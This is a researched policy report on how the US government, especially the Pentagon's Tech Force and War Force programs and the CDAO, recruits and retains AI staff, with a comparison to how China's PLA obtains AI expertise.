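Nextgov/FCW's *GSA official says veterans' preference in federal hiring is hampering tech recruiting* (2026) carried comments that Jenny Mattingley of the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service made to Government Executive. She said that agencies can apply the preference after testing skills, so that they choose only among qualified people. The Pentagon advertisement already uses that order. Civilians who pass may still have to wait while an agency considers the veterans, and some will give up. But if the veterans can do the job, the preference mostly affects who fills a post, not whether it is filled. Waterman doubted that he could find enough cloud experience this way, and a Treasury recruiter replied that the remedy was better training for personnel staff, but neither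 offered figures.

Security checks come after the candidate has accepted the job and its salary. LawAI estimates that clearing an average new hire takes two to six months or more. An interim clearance can save months by letting someone start work if the initial checks raise no concerns. Agencies use it unevenly, perhaps because they overestimate the risk that the final clearance will be denied. No law requires the process to take this long, and officials have cleared political appointees in weeks or even days.

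Jobs that don't require a security clearance can also be slow to fill. According to FedRAMP's *The Government Hiring Process*, applicants for its two-year posts, at GS-13 to GS-15, should expect four to six months or more between the closing date and their first day. Reviewing applications takes one to three weeks, interviews about a month and a tentative offer another three to six weeks. Two to three months can pass before the background check begins, and FedRAMP's managers don't know how far a recruit has got while it is under way.

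The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US computer networks and infrastructure, had the same problem on a larger scale. *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in September 2026 about 250 people the agency had screened and hired were still waiting for clearances. That was more than 40% of the roughly 600 jobs at the agency that the Homeland Security secretary had promised in June to refill. Most of the recruits were not AI specialists, and nobody said how long they had waited or how many had dropped out. Higher pay might persuade more of them to wait, but it would not speed up their clearances.

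After recruits are cleared, a personnel office still has to finish their paperwork. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that even if Hennecken brought her 300 people, her personnel office might take a month to onboard them. Mattingley thinks the loss of many personnel staff in the 2025 cuts is probably slowing hiring further. Hiring outside technology has also been affected. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by the end of 2025 the IRS had onboarded only 50 of the roughly 2,200 people it expected to hire to help process tax returns. Competition from AI companies is unlikely to have caused that shortfall.

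### War Force

In June 2026 OPM and the Pentagon opened a military branch of the program, called War Force after the administration's preferred name for the Defense Department. It recruits "forward deployed engineers" to install and adapt AI and data systems alongside the people who use them. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* says they will work "down to the unit level", but Defense One's *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* reports that most posts are in Washington. *Build with us*, the careers page of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), also directs visitors to the War Force advertisement.

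The terms are much the same as for the rest of Tech Force, with a two-year appointment at GS-14 and pay of up to nearly $200,000. The main difference is that every applicant must be a US citizen who can obtain a Secret or Top Secret clearance. It is unclear how many people the Pentagon wants. OPM wrote of attracting hundreds of applicants, while DefenseScoop's *Trump administration announces ‘War Force’ effort* reported that the Pentagon was looking to hire hundreds.

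The results are unclear as well. Kupor's November total for Tech Force did not include a separate figure for War Force. Under the published timetable, agencies would start interviewing and selecting candidates in August. If clearances took two to six months, the earliest recruits could have started in October, but many would not start until 2027. A low number in November would therefore have been weak evidence about the effect of the pay.

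### Earlier hiring drives

The previous administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people between October 2023 and October 2024, by LawAI's count. Tech Force had about twice as many at work 11 months after its launch. Higher pay may have contributed, but the two programs operated in very different conditions. OPM gave Tech Force a numerical target and a central system for testing candidates. Tech Force was also recruiting for a government that had reduced its hiring. About 122,000 people joined the federal workforce between January 2025 and January 2026, 55% fewer than in 2024, according to a Pew Research Center analysis that Fortune (2026) cites. LawAI gives no salaries for the Surge, so the comparison can't separate the effect of pay from the effects of these other differences.

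The Presidential Management Fellows program is a closer match in design. OPM chose finalists centrally, and agencies then decided whether to interview and hire them. Over the ten years before the program ended in 2025, on average half of the finalists never got a federal job. LawAI suggests two causes: agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and some finalists went elsewhere while they waited. The government was therefore losing approved candidates before it offered Tech Force salaries. LawAI recommended that OPM match Tech Force candidates to agencies, much as a central system matches American medical graduates to hospitals. Under the War Force advertisement, agencies instead choose for themselves, and candidates who decline one tentative offer may lose their chance with other agencies.

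### What the higher salary may have bought

People who think pay matters most can reasonably reply that Tech Force had plenty of candidates because it paid well. The program's leaders say that government often struggles to compete for technologists, partly because companies can usually pay more. On this view, OPM removed the obstacle of low pay and then ran into another. An agency that fixed its hiring process but went back to paying $86,000 might get far fewer good candidates.

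Evidence from Tech Force cannot rule this out, because OPM did not advertise the same jobs at two salaries. The closest comparison is with the 369 IT specialists in Kupor's memo, who had also passed OPM's assessments and were also waiting for posts, but at GS-9 or GS-11, which pay far less. So the government can find qualified people for junior technical work at ordinary salaries. But these candidates did not have to pass Tech Force's technical tests, and the jobs were spread over ten cities, which may have attracted people unwilling to move to Washington.

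The extra money may also have attracted better candidates. Sam Corcos, the Treasury's chief information officer, said in April that he had recruited more than 100 people from what was probably the strongest pool of technical talent the government had ever assembled. Sidle called the candidates impressive. Both men were praising people they had just chosen or were about to choose. A person familiar with the program told Nextgov/FCW that the applicants lacked the usual experience and skills for GS-14, and wondered how their pay would affect the morale of the teams they joined. All three made these judgments before most of the recruits had done any work.

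The job market also complicates the test. The Jackpot's *Trump’s Tech Force Treads Familiar Ground for Former Government Tech Leaders* quotes a critic who doubted that experienced people would choose a workplace as risky as the federal government, but thought a bad job market might make it more appealing to young developers. If she is right, some of the 35,000 came forward because companies were not hiring them, and the same salary would attract fewer people in a better year.

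Tech Force provides little evidence about recruiting senior researchers. Its top salary is less than half of what the median software engineer at an AI company earns, and the best-known researchers earn far more. The work is different too. War Force applicants must show that they can program, interpret requirements and fix faults, and LawAI observes that Tech Force seems to focus more on modernizing old government systems than on evaluating frontier models. An agency that needs someone to test those models for dangerous abilities could find no one suitable even on a long list of Tech Force candidates.

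Senior people also have more to lose under conflict-of-interest rules, because much of their pay may be in shares that they do not yet fully own. OPM tried to remove that obstacle. Participants do not have to sell their stocks, and in March the Justice Department approved an arrangement, which made ethics experts uneasy, that lets managers on loan from companies keep shares they have earned but not yet received. By late May the first such manager was about to start, and more than 15 others were waiting for OPM to match them with an agency. LawAI expects ethics offices to keep examining conflicts case by case, so a manager may accept a post without knowing which decisions they will have to stay out of. Being allowed to keep shares matters little to someone a year out of college who has few or none.

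Job security matters more to that group, and Tech Force offers little of it. Appointments last two years, agencies can extend them to four, and nobody has a right to a federal job afterwards. The Digital Corps paid far less, but it was meant to lead to a permanent career. Politics may also put some people off. Federal workers have sued over application questions that ask candidates for career posts how they would advance the president's executive orders. They argue that the questions are a loyalty test and discourage people from applying.

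Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service, said in January that the share of federal employees under 30 had fallen from 8.9% to 7.9%. He blamed the staff cuts, which had pushed out a disproportionate number of young, tech-savvy employees. The fall therefore reflects whom agencies dismissed more than who wanted to join, though officials often cite the small number of young employees as a sign that government does not appeal to them. In August OPM set a goal that at least 33% of outside hires should be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). The first Tech Force terms end in the spring of 2028, and fellows who want to stay longer will need an extension from their agencies or will have to apply for another federal job.

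## Why AI staff leave the Pentagon

New recruits add little if existing staff leave just as fast. The Pentagon does not know how fast its AI specialists leave because it has never finished identifying them.

In its December 2023 audit, GAO made three recommendations: that the CDAO assign responsibility for defining and counting the AI workforce, that it set a timetable for the work, and that the Pentagon's personnel chief bring the department's workforce plan into line with its AI goals. The Pentagon partly agreed with each. When GAO last updated their status, in September 2025, the first two were open and the third was partly done. The Pentagon had given itself until March 2027 to assign responsibility. Its revised workforce plan includes trial schemes for AI staff, but the measures of success that GAO mentions are more applications and faster hiring, which would not show whether anyone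 stayed.

It is hard to count the AI staff who leave the Pentagon because federal personnel records sort civilians by occupation, and AI isn't a listed occupation. OPM considered adding it but decided against it because people in many different jobs do AI work. In late 2021 and early 2022, the Pentagon surveyed 93 civilians who said they did such work. About a quarter were operations researchers, and the others included computer scientists and meteorologists. If one of those meteorologists left to train models for a company, the records would count only the loss of a meteorologist. The Pentagon wrote five AI job descriptions, each with a code, but GAO found that it had not yet loaded the codes into its personnel systems. CDAO officials said they were waiting for OPM's guidance, and GAO replied that they could start without it.

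### Departures and reorganization at the CDAO

The best-documented losses are at the CDAO. Its first chief, the technology executive Craig Martell, resigned in early 2024. Radha Plumb, an expert in defense acquisition, led the office from April 2024 until the change of administration in January 2025. Douglas Matty, a former Army officer, took over in April 2025.

By May, many of the senior staff had left or were about to leave, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*. They included the deputies for mission analytics and for command and control, the acting deputy for acquisitions, and the director of the Defense Digital Service and her team. The office would not say how many people had left. One official said they were leaving either through the administration's staff cuts or by choice, and called the organization "clearly in crisis".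 A defense official, speaking for the department, said those leaving continued to have opportunities in the private sector, which was more praise for their abilities than an explanation of why they left.

Those who stayed had reason to worry about their jobs. Officials told DefenseScoop that leaders were considering merging the CDAO with other Pentagon organizations. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, were calling current and former employees to ask about the office's leadership and culture.

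The CDAO then abolished the post of chief technology officer and its directorate, which had a budget of more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. An official told DefenseScoop that the effect would be minimal because every other directorate had its own technical staff (*Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*). Bill Streilein, the first chief technology officer, had already returned to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where he worked before joining the government.

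On August 14, 2025, the deputy secretary of defense put the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. The CDAO (2025) said the move would speed up the department's adoption of AI. Margie Palmieri, the deputy chief since 2022, left the same month. DefenseScoop's *Longtime CDAO deputy Margie Palmieri poised to depart defense AI hub* noted that the new leaders had not yet made their vision for the office public. In December, Matty moved to Golden Dome, the administration's missile defense program, after about eight months in charge, and his deputy, Andrew Mapes, became acting chief. Five people led the office in 2024 and 2025, including Palmieri, who filled in during the change of administration.

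Michael gave the fullest official explanation of the losses in an interview for DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort*. He said the office had had great engineers, but "because it wasn't moving to capability, a lot of the good talent left," meaning that their work was not turning into systems the armed forces could use. He blamed private pay for the difficulty of rebuilding the team, since people with sophisticated AI skills can make a lot of money in industry. Michael had arrived on May 20, when the exodus was well under way, and admitted that he knew the earlier period only from outside. As the new boss of a troubled office, he also had a motive to blame its past record rather than the cuts.

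DefenseScoop reports where only two of these people went next. Streilein joined a research laboratory and Matty moved to another Pentagon program, so neither left for an AI company. Others may well have joined one, but nobody has published a list.

### The civilian cuts of 2025

The CDAO was losing people while the whole department was trying to shrink. The Pentagon had 793,155 civilian employees on January 1, 2025 and 714,780 a year later, a fall of 9.9%, according to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026). The fall came partly from departures and partly from a lack of new hires.

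| Pentagon civilians | 2025 | Earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| Left under deferred resignation | 46,229 | no such program |
| Retired early under a special offer | 6,650 | 2,030 in total, 2016–2024 |
| Dismissed while on probation | 1,573 | 1,690 a year on average |
| Newly hired | 33,781 | about 93,200 a year on average |

If 33,781 people joined and the total still fell by 78,375, roughly 112,000 must have left. Nearly half of them left through the deferred resignation and early retirement programs, though some of that group would have retired or resigned that year anyway.

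Under deferred resignation, employees agreed to leave by September 30, and most could stop working months earlier on full pay. Someone on $150,000 who started leave at the beginning of February would have been paid about $100,000 by September 30. The offer would have been most attractive to employees who could easily find another job, probably including AI engineers.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also barred managers from replacing those who left, or filling any other vacant civilian post, without his approval. Army Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (2026) quotes his order of February 28, 2025. The department later exempted some categories of job, but the hiring freeze was still in force in January 2026.

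Before the Pentagon reduces its planned civilian workforce, US law requires it to analyze the effects on seven factors, including readiness and workload. GAO found that the organizations it examined had done some of this analysis, mostly to argue for exemptions, but may not have covered all seven factors. They had little time and poor data. About 550 Army employees said they had been listed by mistake as having applied to resign. Officials elsewhere suspected that the system had counted questions and out-of-office replies as resignations. GAO also found that the Pentagon had no plan to draw lessons from the cuts, and the Pentagon agreed to make one. GAO did not count AI staff separately, so the share of the 78,375 who worked on AI is unknown.

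### How strongly retention responds to pay

Economists describe the effect of pay on leaving with a retention elasticity, the percentage change in staff retained divided by the percentage change in pay. Suppose an office employs 1,000 AI engineers, and 900 are still there a year later. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10% raise would have increased the number who stayed by 5%, to 945.

- Change in staff retained: 45 ÷ 900 = 5%
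- Change in pay: 10%
- Retention elasticity: 5% ÷ 10% = 0.5

The raise cuts the number of engineers who leave from 100 to 55. But the office has to pay the extra $15,000 to all 945 who stay, including the 900 who would have stayed without it. The raises total about $14.2 million, or $315,000 for each of the 45 engineers who stay because of the raise, on top of their ordinary salaries.

The answer also depends heavily on the period measured. If the office keeps 90% of its engineers each year, 349 of the original 1,000 remain after ten years. If it keeps 94.5%, 568 remain, which is 63% more. Over ten years, the same raise and the same yearly behavior therefore give an elasticity of 6.3. An estimate is of little use to a manager who doesn't know what period it covers.

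Nobody has published such an estimate for the Pentagon's AI staff. The closest substitute is *Civilian Cyber Workers in the U.S. Department of Defense* (Mattock, Asch and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study of computer scientists, computer and electronics engineers, and IT managers. Its model assumes that each year an employee compares staying with leaving, weighing pay in either case, pension rights, future prospects and a lasting preference for government work. The model also includes a yearly "shock", meaning anything that year that makes either choice better or worse.

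Mattock and colleagues fitted the model to personnel records from 2000 to 2019 and used it to simulate the effects of training. Training can push people out if it makes them more valuable to other employers than to the Pentagon. Their results for electronics engineers show how sensitive careers can be to small differences in opportunity:

| Simulated training | Change in overall retention |
|---|---|
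| In year 5, outside opportunities improve by a net 1% | −2.8% |
| In year 5, outside opportunities improve by a net 3% | −9% |
| In year 1, outside opportunities improve by a net 1% | −5.8% |
| In year 5, net 3% outside, with three years' service owed | −1.3% |
| The same, with Pentagon pay 1% higher | +3.1% |

Between the last two rows, retention over a career rises by about 4.5% for each 1% increase in pay (an elasticity of 4.5). This is a large response, but it comes from a simulation of one occupation under one training scheme.

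Multiplying that figure by the pay gap for AI engineers would overstate how many leave. The staff in the study were on the General Schedule and earned about as much as similar private workers, so a small change in pay could change whether they stayed. Many AI engineers could more than double their salary by leaving. If each extra 1% of outside pay drove away another 2.8% of them, the Pentagon would have none left. Those who remain presumably have strong reasons other than money, so a raise of a few percent would hardly affect their choice.

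Mattock and colleagues also found that yearly shocks seemed to influence retention more than lasting preferences did. The model does not identify the shocks, but a canceled project or a reorganization would be an example. In an ordinary year, these workers were not especially likely to leave. Of those employed in fiscal 2018, 92% to 94% were still there a year later, compared with 91% of the Pentagon's other civilians. Even with high average retention, the Pentagon could still be losing its most capable people.

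*DoD Cyber Excepted Service Labor Market Analysis* (Knapp, Beaghley and colleagues, 2021), an earlier RAND study, found that pay becomes a bigger problem as careers advance. In the Washington area, the Pentagon paid new cyber staff more than private employers did in all seven roles studied. By mid-career, its software developers earned about $12,000 a year less than their private-sector counterparts, and its cyber operators about $20,000 less. Some units had high turnover and many vacancies, but the study could not determine whether there was a general shortage because personnel offices gave incomplete and inconsistent answers. Between 2010 and 2018, Pentagon managers also made little use of the recruitment and retention payments available to them.

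Lasting changes in pay appear to matter much more than brief ones. *The Federal Civil Service Workforce* (Asch, Mattock and Hosek, 2014) simulated pay freezes for the Pentagon's civilians. According to RAND's summary, a permanent freeze would reduce the retained workforce by 7.3% to 8.5%, while a temporary freeze or unpaid furlough would cause virtually no loss. People who plan a long career can accept a year of poor pay if they expect it to end.

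### Bonuses for people in uniform

Military staff owe a fixed period of service, so they cannot resign as soon as a company makes an offer. RAND studied the Army's cyber operations specialists because commanders feared they would leave for well-paid civilian jobs. According to MeriTalk's *Army Struggles With Re-Enlistment of Cyber Talent*, RAND found that the length of the first service obligation strongly predicted how long soldiers stayed, and advised the Army to keep it long. A long obligation delays departures, but it may also deter recruits who know what they could earn elsewhere.

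The US armed forces spent at least $160 million a year on retention bonuses for cyber staff between 2017 and 2021, according to GAO figures in PSHRA's *U.S. Military Offers Special Pay to Retain Top Cyber Talent*. Most of the career fields GAO examined were more than 80% staffed, but four of six in the Marine Corps were below that level in 2021. Nobody can tell what effect the bonuses had without knowing how many people would have stayed for ordinary pay.

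Starting in 2007, the Army offered captains in general, not technical specialists specifically, $25,000 to $35,000 to serve three more years. The Institute for Defense Analyses estimated that the program gained only about four months of extra service per officer who accepted, because many had intended to stay anyway. Each extra year of service cost about $92,000 in bonuses. About 62% of the direct cost was "economic rent", money beyond what the officers would have needed to stay.

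In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay, which rewards military personnel for developing and maintaining advanced cyber skills. RealClearDefense's *Generating and Retaining Premier Cyber Warriors* (2026) gives October as its planned start. Linking pay to skill may direct more of the money to people with good outside offers. Civilians, who made up much of the CDAO's staff losses, do not qualify for it.

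### When companies hired the professors

Companies have also drawn AI experts out of universities, where pay is lower and the record of departures is longer. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 211 full or partial departures of AI professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. In 149 cases the professor took a job in industry, and in 62 the professor founded an AI company. Jin told a 2019 workshop that departures had grown exponentially since 2010, according to Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*.

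Gofman and Jin found that when more tenured AI professors left, students who graduated four to six years later founded fewer AI companies and raised less money for them. A one-standard-deviation rise in departures was associated with about 5% fewer founders and 20% less early funding. Their preferred explanation is that students had lost the people who could teach them specialized knowledge. Junior staff in a government office may also learn less when senior engineers leave, though student start-ups are only an indirect measure of what junior engineers learn.

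Gofman and Jin say the pay gap makes it "virtually impossible" to keep the best professors, but they also list better computing resources, more data and the chance to apply ideas on a large scale as reasons for leaving. They measured what happened after the professors left and did not test which reason mattered most. Inside Higher Ed reports that Uber hired 40 people from a Carnegie Mellon robotics center in 2015, doubling salaries. But it also cites the view of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, that a distorted job market did not cause the shortage of AI professors.

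Universities are an imperfect guide to the Pentagon for other reasons too. Professors can keep their university posts while working part-time for a company, but conflict-of-interest rules make this much harder for officials. Tenured professors also have secure jobs and choose their own research, and the CDAO's staff had neither advantage in 2025. Many of the professors were leading researchers, who get far larger outside offers than the engineers who install and adapt systems for the armed forces. The study is therefore good evidence that companies can hire away a department's leading researchers even when nobody is trying to cut the department, but weak evidence about how many ordinary technical staff will leave.

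### How much of the loss pay explains

The timing of the extra departures in 2025 is the best reason to doubt that pay caused most of them. Companies had already been paying AI engineers far more than the Pentagon for years. In 2025, the government offered its staff months of paid leave if they resigned, stopped managers from replacing them, considered merging the CDAO with other bodies and abolished a whole technical directorate. These decisions probably caused most of the extra departures, although missing records make it impossible to calculate what percentage they caused among AI staff.

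Pay probably explains more of the ordinary turnover, especially among mid-career engineers with the best outside offers. Low pay also makes other problems more damaging. An engineer may accept half the market salary for work that seems important, then leave when the work stalls. Michael's explanation and pay would each partly explain that departure. An employee with no other job lined up might ignore a resignation offer that a colleague with a job offer from an AI company would take at once.

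If the Pentagon had raised its AI staff's pay in January 2025 but otherwise acted as it did, it might have kept some of the people who left by choice, but it would still have abolished the directorate. Pay is likely to matter more in finding replacements, since new recruits have no colleagues or unfinished projects to keep them there. In the RAND simulation, training that improved outside opportunities by 1% reduced retention twice as much in the first year of service as in the fifth. But the Pentagon hired only about a third of its usual number of civilians in 2025, and higher salaries could not fill posts that managers were not allowed to advertise.

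## How China's military gets AI expertise

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), recruits graduates who could also work for the country's AI companies, and its published salaries are much lower than what those companies pay. China is presumably the large state most able to get AI experts without matching industry pay, because the Chinese Communist Party directly commands the PLA and has far more power over companies and universities than the US government does.

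### Salaries in industry and in the PLA

New graduates who work on large AI models in China earn a median of close to 25,000 yuan a month, or about $3,600. This figure comes from the recruitment company 51job's data on the 2026 graduate job market, according to GMT8 Press' *The average pay raise in 2026 is expected to be 4.0%* (2026). Deep learning engineers earn almost as much, at 24,466 yuan. 51job expected raises of up to 35% for senior AI staff.

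The PLA's civilian staff earn far less. The Audit Office of the Central Military Commission (中央军委审计署), which audits the armed forces, tells graduates what they would earn in a technical post in Beijing. Its recruits mostly do auditing, but the PLA pays all its civilians under a single system, and the office's computing graduates also build and maintain its information systems.

Figures for officers are older. In 2018, an officer at division-leader grade, roughly equal to a US brigadier general, received about 264,000 yuan in total, according to a China Aerospace Studies Institute report cited in The National Interest's *Why Does China Pay its Military Generals So Little?* In 2021 a colonel in Beijing told the South China Morning Post that a 40% pay rise would bring their income to more than 20,000 yuan a month.

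| Post | Monthly pay in yuan | Year |
|---|---|---|
| New large-model engineer at a company (median) | close to 25,000 | 2026 |
| New PLA civilian in Beijing, bachelor's degree | 8,200 (11,000 with housing subsidy) | 2026 |
| New PLA civilian in Beijing, master's degree | 9,000 (12,000 with housing subsidy) | 2026 |
| New PLA civilian in Beijing, doctorate | 11,000 (15,000 with housing subsidy) | 2026 |
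| Colonel in Beijing | more than 20,000 | 2021 |
| Division-leader officer | 22,000 | 2018 |

On salary alone, the company engineer earns about 2.8 times as much as the PLA civilian with a master's degree. Counting the housing subsidy reduces the ratio to about 2.1. Adjusting for tax would reduce it further, because the PLA's higher figures are take-home pay and 51job's are presumably before tax. The PLA also offers its civilians free treatment in military hospitals, places in military kindergartens and a chance of official residence in Beijing, subject to a quota. A graduate from another province may value this residence more than several thousand yuan a month.

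The 40% raise was partly meant to attract and keep talent, so Chinese leaders evidently think pay matters. It is hard to tell from the raise how much pay matters, because it followed sweeping reforms of the PLA that could also have changed who joined and who left. The raise also left officers' pay below industry's. A graduate in a first job at an AI company now earns more than a division leader did in 2018.

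The PLA can pay much more when it badly wants someone. The National University of Defense Technology (国防科技大学), or NUDT, is the only military university in China's program for building world-class universities. For 2025, its aerospace college offered at least 600,000 yuan a year to young Chinese scholars who won a national grant for researchers coming from overseas. It also offered them at least 3 million yuan in initial research funding, 600,000 yuan for settling in and the use of a furnished apartment. The salary alone is twice the median for a new large-model engineer.

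However, the college promised this money only to scholars who came as civilians or on contract. Those who enlisted would also become professors, but on the usual terms for officers of their rank. The offer is evidence that the PLA can bypass its own pay scale, but not that it does so for AI specialists, because the fields were aerospace, mechanics and materials.

None of these figures covers AI staff at the state defense conglomerates, which supply much of the PLA's technology. It is unclear whether those companies pay more like the armed forces or the private sector. The answer matters because they can employ AI engineers without putting them in uniform.

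### Officers and graduate students

From 1998 the PLA trained future officers at 118 civilian universities, but it stopped admitting students to that program in 2017, according to the Jamestown Foundation. It now recruits graduates directly.

For 2026–27, the National University of Defense Technology (国防科技大学, 2026) lists 11 officer posts in research, teaching and engineering. All require a doctorate. Six are open to computer scientists, but only to men. Applicants must have earned each of their degrees at a university or in a discipline that the government has selected for its world-class program.

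An earlier notice from NUDT's science college (国防科技大学, 2022) set a normal age limit of 34 for officers with doctorates. Applicants had to be just graduating, and could not have repeated a year or taken more than six months off from their studies, except for military service. Under rules like these, an engineer who has spent ten years building models at a company could not become an officer by this route, regardless of salary.

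Location may also put some candidates off. *Assessing China's AI Workforce* (Peterson, Luong and Feldgoise, 2023) cites a Chinese government survey in which 78% of AI professionals intended to work in the regions around Beijing, Shanghai or the Pearl River Delta. Four of NUDT's six computing posts are in Changsha or Xi'an, which are outside all three regions.

The PLA also recruits people before they finish their education. The Academy of Military Sciences (军事科学院, 2024) invited graduates of leading universities to join the military and study for a higher degree in subjects including AI, computer science and information security. The recruiting team builds systems for testing AI and finding software vulnerabilities, so the PLA is training some of its own evaluators.

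Few students can use this route. For the 2027 intake, candidates must be exempt from the national graduate entrance exam, an exemption that universities reserve for their best students. They must then pass medical and political checks. Nanchang University's *精英之路* ("The Elite Path", 2026) warns students that the medical check is very strict and lists a body mass index of 18.5 to 24, minimum standards of eyesight and no tattoos. Some military institutions let students who fail the checks enroll as civilians instead.

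Duty and career prospects appear to matter more than money in this kind of recruitment. NUDT's list gives a phone number for every post but no salary, and Nanchang University addresses students who want to serve their country. The PLA offers them a research job or a graduate place at a prestigious institution. Politics matters mainly in the background check, which can only shrink the pool of candidates.

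### Civilian staff and specialist soldiers

Civilian posts have looser physical standards, but hiring for them is slow. Candidates for the 2026 intake had to register by the second week of November 2025 and sat a written exam on December 14. The PLA planned to begin approving and hiring them in May 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *In 2026, the open recruitment of civilian personnel in the military* (2025). Exams, interviews, medicals and political checks fill the roughly six months between the registration deadline and the start of hiring. That is no faster than the four to six months or more that FedRAMP quotes to applicants for US federal technology jobs.

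The PLA also penalizes candidates who withdraw after being selected. *2026年军队文职人员公开招考公告*, the 2026 civilian recruitment notice from the Central Military Commission's Political Work Department (中央军委政治工作部), bars people from applying if they gave up a civilian post in the past three years after the PLA had publicly named them as its choice. A graduate can still leave for a better offer from a company, but cannot return quickly if the job disappoints. The penalty will matter least to AI specialists, because they have the most alternatives.

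Non-commissioned officers (NCOs), the career soldiers who rank below officers, will probably do much of the work of installing and maintaining AI equipment. The PLA has about 850,000 of them, or 42% of its personnel, according to an analysis on Andrew Erickson's website (2024). Another 700,000 are conscripts who serve for two years, which is too short to make much specialist training worthwhile. The PLA therefore needs NCOs to stay, although these totals do not indicate how many soldiers have AI skills.

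A *Foreign Policy* newsletter, reposted on the website Personal Learnings, describes the PLA's pay and benefits as competitive. It reports that a slight majority of enlisted soldiers now have some college education, but that many young people still find the PLA unattractive because life there is isolated and tightly controlled. If so, China has the problem that US commissioners described in 2021, when they said poor working conditions deter people who might have accepted the salary. The newsletter is a journalist's judgment, though, and pay that is competitive for an ordinary soldier may be far less than someone who can program could earn elsewhere.

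### Defense universities and job advertisements

In a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Peterson and colleagues tried to measure demand for AI staff in China's defense and surveillance sectors. They started with 6.8 million Chinese job postings, collected from four large job boards between April and July 2021. A classifier picked out 955,000 in technical occupations, and a search for AI keywords reduced these to 58,229.

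| AI job postings, spring 2021 | Number |
|---|---|
| All employers | 58,229 |
| With surveillance keywords | 2,877 |
| From defense-linked universities | 79 |
| From the PLA itself | 2 |

Both PLA postings came from a research institute in Nanjing that develops drones and training simulators. It wanted one engineer to write image-processing software and another to design aircraft structures. Two postings are far too few for a force of two million, and Peterson and colleagues conclude that the PLA probably recruits through its own channels, such as military job sites and university fairs. The count is therefore a poor guide to how many AI specialists the PLA wants.

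The surveillance figure is also less clear than it looks, because Peterson and colleagues counted any AI posting that mentioned a technique such as facial or speech recognition, which phone makers and banks use too. Only 58 postings named one of the government's surveillance programs. They did not examine salaries or whether anyone filled the jobs, and their study predates the boom in large language models.

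Of the 79 postings from defense-linked universities, all but six came from satellite research institutes rather than the main campuses. Beihang University, an aerospace university in Beijing, advertised 30 AI jobs, none of them in Beijing. Many of these institutes are joint ventures with local governments, which often offer incentives to attract AI talent. A defense university may therefore be able to use local government money to help hire engineers in places where fewer AI companies compete for them.

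Beihang is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", universities that China's industry ministry supervises and that exist mainly to support defense research. Earlier research cited by Peterson and colleagues found that three quarters of the graduates recruited by state defense companies came from these universities. This probably has more to do with careers than with party orders, since students at a defense university are likely to have worked on defense projects and met defense recruiters before they graduate. But without salary figures for the companies, it is impossible to rule out that they simply pay enough to attract these graduates.

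China is also training more people. By 2022 the government had approved 440 universities to offer undergraduate AI majors. Some provinces have many AI programs but relatively few AI jobs. Henan had the fifth-highest number of programs in the country but ranked 15th for AI job postings. Graduates who cannot find AI work nearby may be more willing to accept a military salary, although the most capable can move to Shanghai or Shenzhen.

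### Contracts with companies

The PLA can also buy the work of people it does not employ. Military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military research and supply, dates from 2007 and became central to Xi Jinping's defense policy. One of its aims is to let private firms compete with the state conglomerates for military contracts.

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They used language models to extract the details and checked a sample by hand. They found that 1,560 organizations had won at least one contract, and they looked more closely at the 338 that had won two or more.

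Nearly three quarters of those 338 were "nontraditional vendors", companies that reported no state ownership. Two thirds of these companies had started after 2010. The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts in total, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions, but only about three each over two years. The biggest individual suppliers were mostly old ones, and 11 of the top 15 were state-owned companies or research institutions linked to defense.

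The contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. At 2026 salaries, that would pay six newly graduated large-model engineers for a year, with nothing left for computers, managers or profit. Most contracts were worth relatively little, so the typical one would pay for fewer engineers. CSET later analyzed what the PLA asks companies to build and found that many projects had to be finished within three to six months.

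Companies have commercial reasons to bid for such small jobs. According to McFaul and colleagues, a first contract can lead to others that the PLA does not advertise, which often have higher profit margins than civilian sales. Registered military suppliers also receive subsidies and improve their reputations. The PLA seems able to find suppliers without compelling them, since 3,789 organizations bid for at least one contract. An official could still privately press a company to help, and a public award notice would not record that pressure.

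The study also excludes classified contracts, which may well include the most advanced work, and some of the nominally private companies almost certainly have hidden ties to the state. McFaul and colleagues are unsure whether military-civil fusion caused the spread of private suppliers. The data are only indirect evidence about personnel, because they cover the organizations that sold something to the PLA but not the engineers who did the work, what they were paid or whether they included leading AI researchers.

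The PLA may not need a contract with a developer to use its language models. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges it very likely that the PLA and China's defense industry have adapted existing models, both Chinese and foreign, for intelligence work. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters. The PLA then gets the results of years of highly paid research for free and needs only engineers who can adapt the model to military data. It still has to recruit those engineers, but they are more numerous and cost less to hire than the researchers who trained the model.

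### Obstacles that Chinese authors describe

Chinese officers and defense researchers discuss their military's difficulties with AI in specialist journals. For another CSET study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 articles from such journals, published from 2020 to 2022, and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using military AI. People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defense industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The rest had other authors or gave no affiliation.

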